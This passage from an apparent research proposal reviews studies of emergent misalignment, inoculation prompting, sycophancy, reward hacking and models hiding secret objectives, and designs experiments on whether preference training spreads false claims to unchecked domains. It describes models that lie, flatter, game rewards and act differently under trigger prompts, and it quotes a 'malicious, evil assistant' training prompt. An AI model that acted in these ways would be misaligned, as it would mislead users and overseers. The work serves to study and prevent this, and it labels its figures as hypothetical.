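Most of the existing experiments use supervised fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisits work from 2025 in which Betley and others trained models to write insecure code that users had not asked for. The models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects and sometimes lied about factual questions. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA was 47.4%, lower than before training. One control used secure code instead, and another kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the effect depended on the request as well as the code. Training on incorrect medical advice can also cause misbehavior on unrelated subjects, which Marks and colleagues attribute to a greater weight on malicious or sarcastic characters.

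Two papers from 2025 developed the idea behind the teaching control into inoculation prompting, in which the experimenter adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and removes it for testing. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and it greatly reduced the misalignment in all three. On the insecure-code data, they also tried a meaningless string and a placebo that resembled a successful prompt but did not mention errors in the code. Neither worked, which suggests that the prompt's meaning mattered.

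One of the three datasets contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nonetheless perceives malice in these answers. That would reconcile the result with the persona account, but few people would have predicted it. In the lake experiment, a panel could record a prediction before training by reading the answers with their notes and rating how dishonest each speaker seems.

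Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a test of truthfulness in *Inoculation Prompting*, a different paper from the one by Tan and colleagues with the same main title. They trained Gemma 2B Instruct to praise users for correct solutions to arithmetic problems and then work through the problem. The users were always right in training, so the agreement was always true, but the model also learned to agree with wrong solutions. Most prompts that told the model the user was correct reduced this sycophancy, both on the same kind of problem and on others. Prompts asking for praise mostly failed to reduce it, and unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" also performed poorly.

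The effect can depend on a single word. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". An experiment that tests only one fiction note could miss a real effect, so it seems wise to try several.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested inoculation with DPO. They taught Llama-3.1-8B traits such as overconfidence by altering the data for 5% of the prompts in both SFT and DPO. In the altered DPO pairs, the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected answer was neutral. Inoculation prompts substantially reduced the traits compared with ordinary DPO on the altered data, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. This is encouraging for the lake design, but overconfidence differs from stating something the model represents as false, and the main comparison had no arm with an irrelevant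 prompt.

Reward hacking can also spread to other misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Dubiński and colleagues, found that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's own reinforcement-learning environments. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the training prompt that called hacking acceptable had a similar effect. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites later work by Wong and colleagues (2026) in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

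### Less pressure or a different inference

A prompt can reduce spillover without changing any inference about the speaker. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Anthropic's summary of the work by Wichers and colleagues also attributes the effect to reduced pressure. In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the same project, a project member rejects the original theory that the prompt works by making the rewarded behaviour obedient. The commenter thinks the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

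Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better against it. The correlation was 0.57 in two settings, 0.69 in a third and 0.90 in a fourth. Reduced pressure explains this directly, but persona selection is also consistent with it, because a bad answer is weaker evidence about the speaker when the prompt makes any character likely to give it.

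The DPO design can help separate the two explanations because it removes most of the initial difference in pressure. The experimenter should still measure how strongly each arm has learned to prefer the chosen answers, using new pairs with that arm's note included, and compare the arms at equal levels of learning. If the fiction arm still makes fewer false claims to sincere anglers, reduced pressure is a less likely explanation.

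### Character directions and training data

If training on a false answer changes the model's character, the change may be visible in its activations. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active with emergent misalignment. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, and strengthening or weakening it changed how often the model misbehaved. Marks and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions in activation space for traits including sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, and showed that both prompts and training data could move a model along them.

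For the lakes, a proposed test would fit a direction in the model's activations that separates replies by careful characters from replies by bluffing ones, using subjects unrelated to fishing. The experimenter would then measure each arm's activations along that direction at the end of a sincere question, before the model has written anything false. Persona selection predicts a shift towards bluffing in the plain arm and a much smaller shift in the fiction arm. Steering the plain arm back along the direction should reduce its false claims, while steering equally strongly along a random direction should not. If the activations shift but steering has no effect, the shift would be weak evidence for persona selection, because the direction might only reflect the style of the training answers.

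Bhalla and colleagues also used steering during training instead of a prompt. They pushed the model's activations towards the unwanted trait so that the model would need to learn less of it from DPO, and this also reduced the trait. In the lake experiment, a steering arm would contain no unusual words that the model could associate with its false answers, although the model might learn to depend on the added activations.

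Some changes of character go deeper than others. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same base model, recipe and number of examples for character training and emergent-misalignment training. The misaligned models defended their false statements more often and showed a larger shift on the probe. Models trained to speak as historical figures mostly retracted their falsehoods when challenged. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that emergent misalignment damages the model's representation of personas as well as shifting weight between them. If so, asking the model to play a careful character might not recover the truth, even if the problem began with a persona shift. Testing how well the models in each arm can play several assigned characters would help identify such damage.

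A model learns its characters in pre-training, so an experimenter can also vary them there. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of malign AI systems to pre-training data made the assistant more malign, and that adding benign ones had the opposite effect. A proposed experiment on truthfulness would pre-train two small models on the same numbers of true and false statements. One model's documents would come from writers who are each reliable on every subject or on none, and the other's from writers who are each reliable on some subjects but not others. If preference training then rewards falsehoods on one subject, persona selection predicts more spillover to other subjects in the model that learned from consistent writers. The drift account gives no reason to expect a difference if the grading is the same.

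*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) trained models towards particular ethical characters using one narrow category of harmful request. It chose test categories with very different meanings, which is a useful precaution for this kind of test. A check for overlap found 2 misplaced prompts out of 700 for one pair of categories and none for the other.

### Attachment to an unusual prompt

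The main rival explanation for inoculation is that the model learns to give false answers when the added note is present. If so, removing the note for the test would hide the behaviour, and an irrelevant note would work as well as one about fiction.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examined this possibility in seven setups based on the papers by Tan, Wichers and their colleagues. In one, Qwen2.5 learned from answers that were both playful and in French. Training with a fixed prompt that asked only for playfulness suppressed both traits at test time, and some irrelevant prompts also suppressed them partly or fully. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rewordings restored most of the French and increased playfulness only slightly.

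Rewording was less helpful in other setups. On insecure code, it removed the protection against emergent misalignment, and one irrelevant prompt had protected the model significantly. Even replacing one ordinary system prompt with another between training and testing lowered the misalignment. But in a setup with answers in capitalised Spanish, irrelevant prompts made the learned traits spread more. Each result came from a single training run. The post concludes that real inoculation explains most of the effect when the technique works well, but that attachment explains part of the measured effect, and that this part varies with the setup.

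Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment by restoring parts of the training context. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar classroom framing. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. For GPT-4o, the rate with the classroom framing was 0.3%.

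Prompts with innocent or opposite meanings could also trigger the behaviour. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when told that it was a truthful assistant. The same instruction did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", so training may both tie behaviour to a prompt and change the model's character. Persona selection does not by itself predict that telling a model it is truthful would bring out the worse character.

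### Controls that separate the explanations

The table shows hypothetical rates of false claims in response to sincere questions about lakes outside the training pairs. Each column shows the rates expected if a single explanation were entirely correct and the rate before training were 12%.

| Arm and test | Persona selection | Attachment to the note | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no note | 45% | 45% | 45% |
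| Irrelevant, note removed | 45% | 12% | 45% |
| Irrelevant, note restored | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Fiction, note removed | 12% | 12% | 45% |

Real results will probably reflect both attachment and the meaning of the fiction note. If the rates without notes were 45% in the plain arm, 30% in the irrelevant arm and 12% in the fiction arm, attachment would account for about 15 points of the 33-point difference between the plain and fiction arms, and meaning for about 18. This assumes that the model attaches its answers equally strongly to both notes, which could be tested by using several notes of each kind.

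Restoring the fiction note is less informative, because the note calls for a false answer and the original checkpoint would often give one. The experimenter should also run every test prompt on that checkpoint and count only the difference between its answers and the trained model's. A better test note for the fiction arm would have a similar form but call for the truth, such as "The reply will be a line in our club's guidebook". If the trained model answered falsely under that note and the original checkpoint answered correctly, this would suggest that training had linked false answers to the form of the note.

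A stronger control would use the same words in every arm. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then reduced how much the model learned to speak Spanish from later training, about as much as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. A matching prompt about Alice, a character who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect, so the method isn't fully reliable.

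A proposed version for the lakes would start with two checkpoints. One would learn from documents that Aldous Finch is a novelist collecting lines for a boastful guide, and the other that he is an angler planning a holiday. The experimenter would need to check that each checkpoint knows who Finch is and replies to him accordingly. Both would then go through DPO on identical prompts and answers, with the note "This reply is for Aldous Finch" in every prompt. If the model that learned Finch is an angler made more false claims to other people, attachment to unusual words could hardly explain the difference.

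If the models in each arm learned equally well, a lower false-claim rate in the novelist arm would be strong evidence for persona selection. Similar rates in all arms would favour drift, especially if they fell together when the experimenter reduced the share of pairs in which the falsehood won. Neither account predicts that irrelevant notes would suppress false claims as well as fiction notes, or that the model trained in the fiction arm would mislead sincere anglers more than the one trained in the plain arm. In the latter case, the model might have learned to treat every angler's question as a request for a story, which a few follow-up questions could reveal.

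### A yoked imitation arm

Fixed pairs leave out the part of preference training in which the model searches for answers that earn reward. In animal-learning research, a yoked subject receives whatever another subject's behaviour has earned. A new arm based on this idea, proposed here, would train one model by reinforcement learning and a second to imitate the answers that the first was rewarded for.

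Two models, a leader and a follower, start from the same SFT checkpoint. Whenever one of the leader's answers scores above its group's average, the experimenter logs the answer, its prompt and the training step. The follower trains to imitate these answers in the same order and receives no reward. A third copy of the checkpoint imitates an equal number of the leader's answers chosen at random, which controls for further training on text in the leader's style.

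The follower is trained on the winning answers, including what they imply about a speaker, but not on losing answers or answers it generated itself. It shouldn't also receive the losing answers with their negative weights, because with identical settings that would largely repeat the leader's training. The difference between leader and follower therefore combines the effects of training on losing answers and training on the model's own answers.

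Dubiński and colleagues provide the closest existing evidence on the second of these. Their Obvious Lies dataset has 6,000 trivia questions with confident wrong answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on either its own answers or those of Qwen3-32B, in both cases with a system prompt requesting wrong answers. When that prompt was restored for testing, 11.6% of the model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. In a similar test, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not reduce misalignment. Misalignment also increased as the training answers became less probable under the model being trained. A follower that drifts away from its leader might therefore show extra spillover just because the logged answers have become less probable under it, so the experimenter should track their probability throughout.

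Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three copies make these false claims on new questions:

| Model | Questions graders can check | Questions graders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 8% | 55% |
| Follower | 22% | 38% |
| Imitator of random answers | 11% | 16% |

If the follower made false claims on checkable questions, that would favour persona selection, since training on rewarded text alone would have spread dishonesty to questions where truthful answers had been rewarded. If truthfulness differed more between checkable and other questions in the leader than in the follower, that would favour drift, because the leader had learned by trial and error where false claims earned reward. If the follower matched the leader on both kinds of question, the rewarded text would be enough to explain the result, but the match would not identify the cause. The log contains mostly true answers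 to checkable questions and many false answers to the rest, so the follower could learn the difference by imitation.

The log also lets the experimenter reframe answers that reinforcement learning discovered. Two more followers could imitate the same logged answers, one with fiction notes and one with irrelevant notes. Because these followers learn by imitation, the difference in training pressure described earlier would return, and the experimenter would again have to compare them at equal levels of learning. If the fiction notes still removed most of the follower's false claims to sincere anglers, while the leader still made many, the leader's remaining falsehoods would be easier to attribute to its search for reward than to the character its answers implied.

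## Testing domains that graders could not check

Persona selection and rater-verifiability drift can differ on how far a habit of making false claims should spread to new subjects. The obvious test is a held-out unverifiable domain, a subject that is absent from preference training and whose answers graders could not have checked. Such a test seems impossible to score, because the answers cannot be checked.

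### Sealed answers

The paradox disappears once the grader and the experimenter have different information. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes tasks whose answer follows from the question only with some further context. Anyone who has that context can check an answer quickly. In a domain built for an experiment, only the experimenter has it.

An answer is sealed here if the experimenter recorded it before training and kept it from the graders, the reward model and whoever writes the training prompts. Four kinds of material can supply sealed answers.

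| Source | Example | Main strength | Likely leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | The main fish in a made-up lake | The experimenter sets the truth and can assign it at random | The model may treat the facts as fiction |
| Unpublished measurements | Readings from a temperature logger in a real lake | The facts are real, and no training text contains them | General knowledge may narrow the answer down, or an early summary may be online |
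| Questions that resolve later | Whether a river authority will close a weir before March | Nobody has the answer during training | The event may happen before training ends, or the wording may leave the outcome open to dispute |
| Expert-only material | Which of two parasites a slide shows, from a written description | The model may really know the answer | Graders may find it with a search engine or an AI assistant, and experts may disagree |

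These sources allow two kinds of test. When a model has learned a fact from the experimenter's documents or from specialist literature, the experimenter can test whether a false claim about it contradicts the model's measured belief. The model cannot know an unpublished reading or a future event, so in those cases the experimenter can test only whether it admits its ignorance or overstates its confidence.

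For future events, the experimenter should therefore ask for a probability p and score it with (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose, as an invented example, that a certain kind of event happens 60% of the time. A model that always forecasts 90% will average 0.33, and one that always forecasts 60% will average 0.24. A single confident forecast that turns out wrong is much weaker evidence of a bluff than a poor average over many forecasts.

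*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) provides a precedent for using expert-only material. Its tasks were ones on which specialists succeed but unaided people and current AI systems fail. A test of honesty would have to relax the requirement that AI systems fail and include questions that the model gets right when asked neutrally. In the study, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or unaided people, so a lay grader with a chat window may be able to check a good deal of "expert-only" material.

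Before training, the experimenter can test whether graders are unable to verify the sealed answers. Graders who use their normal tools on pairs with planted errors should pick the true version only about half the time. The starting model should also perform at chance on any sealed answer it is not supposed to know.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

In the proposed design, a model learns from documents about the invented lakes and a set of invented lighthouses, but preference training covers only the lakes. In one arm, the graders have every lake's survey record, and the experimenter then tests the model on lighthouse questions that no grader could have checked. In the reverse arm, the graders have no lake records, and the test uses lighthouse questions that graders could check. A second pair of runs swaps the two subjects, in case the model tends to make more false claims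 about one than the other. Every arm needs a demonstration-only counterpart.

Nobody grades the lighthouse answers during training, so their checkability cannot affect any reward. Checkability can affect the model's answers only through a cue, such as the register letter in the lake experiment. A model trained entirely on checked questions, or entirely on unchecked ones, cannot learn what the letter means. The design therefore needs a third arm in which graders can check half of the lake questions and the letter shows which half.

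| Lake questions in training | Lighthouse questions in the test | Persona selection | Rater-verifiability drift | Output-only change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All checked | Uncheckable | False claims fall, if the rewarded answers suggest a careful speaker | False claims fall if the questions share cues with the lake questions, and otherwise hold steady | The model reports known facts more often, and measured belief stays the same |
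| None checked | Checkable | False claims rise, if the rewarded answers suggest a bluffer | False claims rise with shared cues, unless the model already has a cue for checking | The model makes more false claims, but a neutral question or probe still recovers the truth |
| Half checked, marked by letter | Both letters | False claims change by a similar amount under both letters | False claims rise under the "unchecked" letter and hold or fall under the other | Measured belief stays the same under both letters |

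Good grading might make the model truthful everywhere, including on lighthouses that no grader could check. This result would be consistent with drift, because graders with every record hardly ever reward a bluff, so drift predicts no loss of truthfulness in this arm. The result would favour persona selection only if the improvement also extended to subjects and wordings unlike those in training. It would count against persona selection if training made the model much more truthful about lakes but left the lighthouse answers unchanged, provided a panel had judged beforehand that the rewarded answers suggested a generally careful speaker. The arm with both letters remains the best test, because it allows a comparison within one model.

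The checked arm also needs questions that the SFT checkpoint answers dishonestly. If the checkpoint already answers every lake question truthfully, preference training has little to correct, and the lack of any improvement on lighthouse questions is uninformative. Researchers should run a pilot to find prompts on which the checkpoint makes false claims about facts it knows.

Testing for output-only change in a new domain requires particular care with the probe. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that truth probes transferred well between most domains but failed on sycophantic lies and on lies told because the context reversed what counted as a good answer. Training a probe on all the domains together restored strong performance. A probe fitted on statements about lakes could therefore fail on flattering answers about lighthouses even if the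 model still separates true from false there. The experimenter should also fit a probe on statements about lighthouses and test it on separate ones.

### The shop assistants outside the shop

The published result closest to the no-checking arm comes from the Marketplace experiment, in which shoppers gave feedback before they could verify a product's features. *Machine Bullshit* also tested the trained Llama-3-8B on two sets of prompts from outside the Marketplace setting. The first, BullshitEval, has 2,400 scenarios that combine 100 assistant roles, four contexts per role and six kinds of question. The context may mention a strength, mention a weakness, leave a critical feature unspecified or give no details. The second set tests political neutrality and covers political opinions, conspiracy theories and universal rights.

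An AI judge checked the replies for four kinds of misleading language. The table shows how much the share of replies containing each kind rose after RLHF. *Machine Bullshit* reports these increases as percentages, but they are presumably percentage points.

| Kind of language | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric (fluent wording without substance) | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
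| Paltering (true statements chosen to mislead) | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Weasel words (vague qualifiers) | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

All four kinds increased on both outside sets, so some of the effect spread beyond the shop. Unverified claims are the closest of the four to the false-claim rate, and their increase was about 17% as large on BullshitEval as in the shop, and about 8% as large on political prompts. Weasel words spread more, with an increase on both sets about 37% as large as in the shop, but a vague qualifier is not a false claim and may be only a change of style.

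BullshitEval is also fairly similar to the shop, since its assistants typically recommend products and services or give expert guidance. Unverified claims increased less on political prompts, as drift predicts when fewer cues are shared. This result also fits a salesperson persona, which is less relevant to a political discussion. As in the shop, there was no demonstration-only arm. The labels are also uncertain, because human raters barely agreed with each other on these categories (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the AI judge matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases.

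### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers have spent longer on the related problem of whether a model trained on easy questions that people can label reliably also improves on hard ones. An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports an early test in which models trained on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles improved on easy puzzles but underperformed on hard ones.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) was more encouraging. It measured how much of the benefit of training on hard questions a model could get from easy ones:

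share recovered = (A_easy − A_none) / (A_hard − A_none).

Each A is the accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, no questions or hard questions. For example, if these accuracies were 56%, 40% and 60%, the share would be 80%. Hase and colleagues found shares of 70% to 100%, with signs that the share fell when the hard questions were much harder than the easy ones. They also point out that such studies can only use hard questions that already have reliable labels.

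*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used competition mathematics problems from levels 1 to 3 for training and levels 4 and 5 for testing, to test whether models that evaluate answers transfer better than models that write them. According to a summary in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), reward models could generalise to harder problems even where models fine-tuned on easy data did not. This matters for the checked arm because a reward model fitted to checkable answers may later grade uncheckable ones.

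Kordi and colleagues ran a more detailed test and found less transfer. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θ − β))],

where θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance on one with β = 2. They sorted each of six datasets into ten bins by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one bin at a time and tested it on the other nine. Transfer was best between neighbouring bins and weakened as the gap grew, sometimes leaving the model worse than before training. The pattern was broadly similar in seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

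These studies measure whether a model can solve a problem, not whether it reports what it represents as true. They suggest that a gap in difficulty can weaken transfer without any change in honesty.

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) proposed using experiments on 69 pairs of training and test sets to stand in for the step from answers developers can verify to answers they cannot. A reward model based on LLaMA-30B, trained only to judge Python programs, judged answers to US history questions with 84% accuracy. But after training on ordinary instructions, reward models often preferred a disobedient answer if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying.

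Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models favoured personas that resemble internet text, and had not learned to judge whether an answer follows instructions. LLaMA-30B chose the more predictable answer on 70% of the test examples, while its accuracy averaged 66%. A held-out test could therefore overstate how well truthfulness transfers if all its true answers sound natural. Some of the lighthouse facts should be surprising and paired with a more predictable falsehood.

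### Honesty training on untrained subjects

More recent studies train honesty directly and test it elsewhere, with mixed results. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues. In each one, the model answered a factual question and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The honesty carried over to long, unrelated tasks in which the prompt gave the model a secret objective and told it not to reveal it. When asked directly, the trained model admitted the objective almost every time, while the original model never did. When there was no secret objective, the trained model falsely admitted to one in only 0% to 1% of cases, so it had not simply learned to confess regardless of the truth.

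Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found much less transfer. They collected lies from open models in 12 settings, then trained Gemma-3 models on half of the types of lie to classify whether an answer in a transcript was a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types, barely better than prompting without training.

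The difference may come from what the models had to report. In *Spilling the Beans*, the prompt stated the secret objective, and the score depended on whether the model admitted having been given it. Hopkins and colleagues studied some lies whose causes the model may have been unable to identify, such as a star beside the wrong option. Their labels were also less certain, since about a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

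OpenAI has trained models to write a separate "confession" about whether their answers followed instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* reports that this works without labels showing whether the model complied, which would be useful in domains that graders cannot check. It also reports that confessions usually fail because the model is genuinely confused. A confession can therefore expose a false claim only if the model recognises that the claim is false.

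*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) shows why such studies need an ordinary-training control. It fine-tuned censored models on several datasets designed to make them more honest, and on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Training on Alpaca also produced high honesty scores. In the crossed design, the demonstration-only arm is this control.

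### Difficulty, knowledge and wording

None of these studies varied what graders could check, so someone would still have to run the crossed design. Even if the grading worked as planned, three differences between lakes and lighthouses could distort the result.

Lighthouse questions may be harder. The experimenter should match the two sets on difficulty, but people's impressions poorly predict how difficult a question is for a model. Kordi and colleagues found that answer length had a correlation of 0.56 with their model-based difficulty on a mathematics dataset and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. School grade and expert ratings were also mostly weak predictors. A practical alternative is to measure difficulty by the SFT checkpoint's success rate over, say, 20 attempts at each question, with neutral wording.

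The model may also know less about lighthouses. If experimenters test its recall before preference training, they can compare only facts it knew. Where no such test exists, an estimate of the model's capability can help. Clymer and colleagues train a model on one domain, measure its accuracy on another, and divide that by the accuracy it can reach when trained on examples from the second domain. If the model gets 60% right and could reach 75%, its score is 80%. This score can understate honesty, because the examples from the second domain may teach the model facts it did not know.

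Another check is to supply the missing fact. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) gave an AI system a short document containing the knowledge a task required, without changing the instructions. Across 15 tasks, the system went from failing completely to succeeding in most attempts. For the lighthouses, the experimenter could put the relevant logbook entry in the prompt. If the false claims then disappear, ignorance probably caused them, but if they persist, the model is contradicting a record in its prompt.

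False claims can spread to a new domain because of familiar wording, which has little to do with truthfulness. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. For example, training on false denials of the ability to make pictures from text characters helped detect deliberate underperformance at chess, which also involves claiming an inability. The experimenter should prepare two versions of each lighthouse question, one that copies the phrasing of the lake prompts and one written by somebody who has never seen those prompts. The register letter also needs a reworded version, perhaps a sentence about who will review the reply. If false claims increase only with the old wording, the model has probably learned to respond to a phrase.

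### Removing a bias towards one verdict

Bottman and Oblomkov's code task showed that a learned preference for one verdict can be mistaken for a change in honesty. Adding questions on which the favoured verdict is right controls for this.

In this example with invented numbers, visitors ask whether a lighthouse is open to the public. The experimenter first tests 100 closed lighthouses. The demonstration-only arm gives a false "yes" for 20 of them, and the arm trained on unchecked lake questions does so for 50. False claims seem to have spread substantially to a new subject. The experimenter then adds 100 open lighthouses.

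| Lighthouses | Demonstration-only arm | Preference arm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 closed, false "yes" | 20 | 50 |
| 100 open, false "no" | 50 | 20 |
| All 200, false claims | 70 (35%) | 70 (35%) |

The apparent spread has gone because the total number of false claims did not change. Preference training made the model say "yes" to 30 more visitors in each group, which added 30 false claims and removed 30 others. With 200 questions per arm, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 9 percentage points, so the test could miss a small effect. Variation between training runs would widen the margin.

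The overall false-claim rate does not always cancel this neatly. A better measure of how well the answers separate open lighthouses from closed ones is

d′ = z("yes" rate when open) − z("yes" rate when closed),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. (This d′ is unrelated to the checkability d.) Both arms have a d′ of 0.84. Now suppose that a model starts with "yes" rates of 80% and 20%, and a pure bias raises them to 95% and 50%. Its false-claim rate rises from 20% to about 27%, although d′ stays at about 1.7. If preference training had instead left the rates at 55% and 50%, d′ would be only 0.13, and the answers would hardly depend on the truth.

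A correction of this kind can also remove the effect the experiment is looking for. A flatterer says "yes" when a visitor hopes for it, so if every visitor hopes the lighthouse is open, flattery looks the same as a bias toward the word "yes". As with the anglers, some visitors should therefore hope for a "no". Here half of them should, perhaps because they want to photograph the lighthouse without crowds. A word bias adds about as many "yes" answers in both halves, while a flatterer tells the second half "no". The experimenter should treat the bias as separate from a change of character only after making this comparison.

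The same calculation works for the Marketplace results if claims that a feature was present take the place of "yes" answers. For Llama-3-8B, d′ falls from 2.3 before RLHF to 1.5 after. For Llama-2-7B, *Machine Bullshit* reports that such claims rose from 76.5% to 94.5% when the feature was present and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was absent, which lowers d′ from 1.6 to 1.0. A pure bias that produced the same rise for present features would have raised false claims to about 37% in Llama-3-8B and 50% in Llama-2-7B, but the actual figures were 67.9% and 70.9%. If bell curves of equal width describe these answers, verdict bias explains a large part of the rise in false claims on Marketplace, but not all of it. The same correction can't be made for BullshitEval and the political prompts, because their results count kinds of language rather than true and false verdicts.

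## A combined study worked through with numbers

The tests of grader access, framing, probes and held-out subjects can all use the same set of trained models. The study proposed below combines these tests, and all its results are invented. It uses the lakes and lighthouses again and trains the models with DPO on fixed pairs of answers.

### Six arms

The study starts from an SFT checkpoint that has learned the facts from documents. The experimenter samples several of its answers to each of 6,000 messages and keeps one true and one false answer per message. In 4,000 of the messages, an angler asks about the fish in a lake. The other 2,000 are questions about permit prices, which any grader can check.

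One group of graders sees each lake's survey record when choosing between the answers, and another group does not. The experimenter then adds either the fiction note or the irrelevant note from the framing experiment to every training prompt. Either note can be paired with either group's choices, so access and framing vary independently.

| Arm | Who chooses | Note | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, plain | Graders with the record | Irrelevant | DPO |
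| Checked, fiction | Graders with the record | Fiction | DPO |
| Unchecked, plain | Graders without the record | Irrelevant | DPO |
| Unchecked, fiction | Graders without the record | Fiction | DPO |
| Demonstration-only | Graders without the record | Irrelevant | Imitation of the chosen answers |
| Random preference | A coin toss | Irrelevant | DPO |

The plain arms include an irrelevant note as a control. If the model learned to make false claims only when a note was added, this would hide those claims equally in the plain and fiction arms. The model has the information about the fish in every arm, so varying access changes only what the graders know, unlike in the repaired QuALITY experiment.

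The random-preference arm shows what DPO does to the model when the choices carry no information. It checks for general damage but is only roughly comparable to the other arms, since coin tosses give the model few consistent patterns to learn and may leave it closer to the SFT checkpoint.

### From the facts to the sealed tests

| Step | What the experimenter does | What to fix before the next step |
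|---|---|---|
| 1. Invent the facts | Draws the fish and the lighthouse details at random and reserves half the lakes for testing | The answer key and the split |
| 2. Teach them | Trains the SFT checkpoint on documents and asks neutral questions | The rule for excluding facts the model did not learn |
| 3. Write the pairs | Samples answers and labels them true or false | The pairs |
| 4. Measure checkability | Plants errors for both groups of graders | The required levels, such as d above 0.9 with the record and below 0.1 without it |
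| 5. Rate the notes | Asks a panel how dishonest the speaker of each false answer seems under each note | The notes and the predictions |
| 6. Fit the probe | Uses the taught checkpoint, before any preference training | The layer, direction and cutoff |
| 7. Train the arms | Runs all six from the same checkpoint | The settings, the final step, the number of runs and the faults that justify a rerun |
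| 8. Open the sealed tests | Asks sincere questions, without notes, about reserved lakes, permits and lighthouses | The contrasts and the smallest effect that matters, both before step 7 |

Half of the people asking should hope for a "yes" that is true, and half for a "yes" that is false, so that researchers don't mistake a bias towards one word for dishonesty.

Recording the criteria in advance makes it harder to lower them later. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, set success criteria before applying reinforcement learning to a model that reasons in Greek. The model's compliance with an instruction to think in English rose by 9.1 points, which they reported as falling short of their criterion. For a similar reason, the rule about reruns allows a run to be repeated after a machine crash but not because its false-claim rate was surprising.

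### The contrasts

Let CP, CF, UP and UF be the average false-claim rates in the four main arms on sincere questions about the reserved lakes. C and U mean checked and unchecked, while P and F mean plain and fiction. Then

access effect = ½[(UP − CP) + (UF − CF)]

framing effect = ½[(UP − UF) + (CP − CF)]

interaction = (UP − CP) − (UF − CF).

The interaction is the part of the access effect that the fiction note removes. Persona selection predicts a large interaction, because the note matters only where false answers win, which happens mainly in the unchecked arms. Drift predicts an interaction near zero.

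The other subjects need separate contrasts. For the permit questions, the experimenter calculates UP − CP, which is the permit spillover, and UF − CF. For the lighthouses, UP − CP is the held-out change.

For the frozen probe, let D be the demonstration-only arm:

ranking change = AUROC in UP − AUROC in D

cutoff change = accuracy at the old cutoff in UP − the same accuracy in D.

Subtracting D removes any shift due to further training alone.

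### Four possible worlds

Suppose the model made false claims in reply to 14% of the lake questions before preference training. The next table gives hypothetical rates after training, in percent.

| World | CP | CF | UP | UF | Demonstration-only | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly drift | 8 | 8 | 44 | 42 | 30 | 15 |
| Mainly persona selection | 8 | 9 | 40 | 13 | 27 | 15 |
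| Both | 8 | 8 | 50 | 28 | 35 | 15 |
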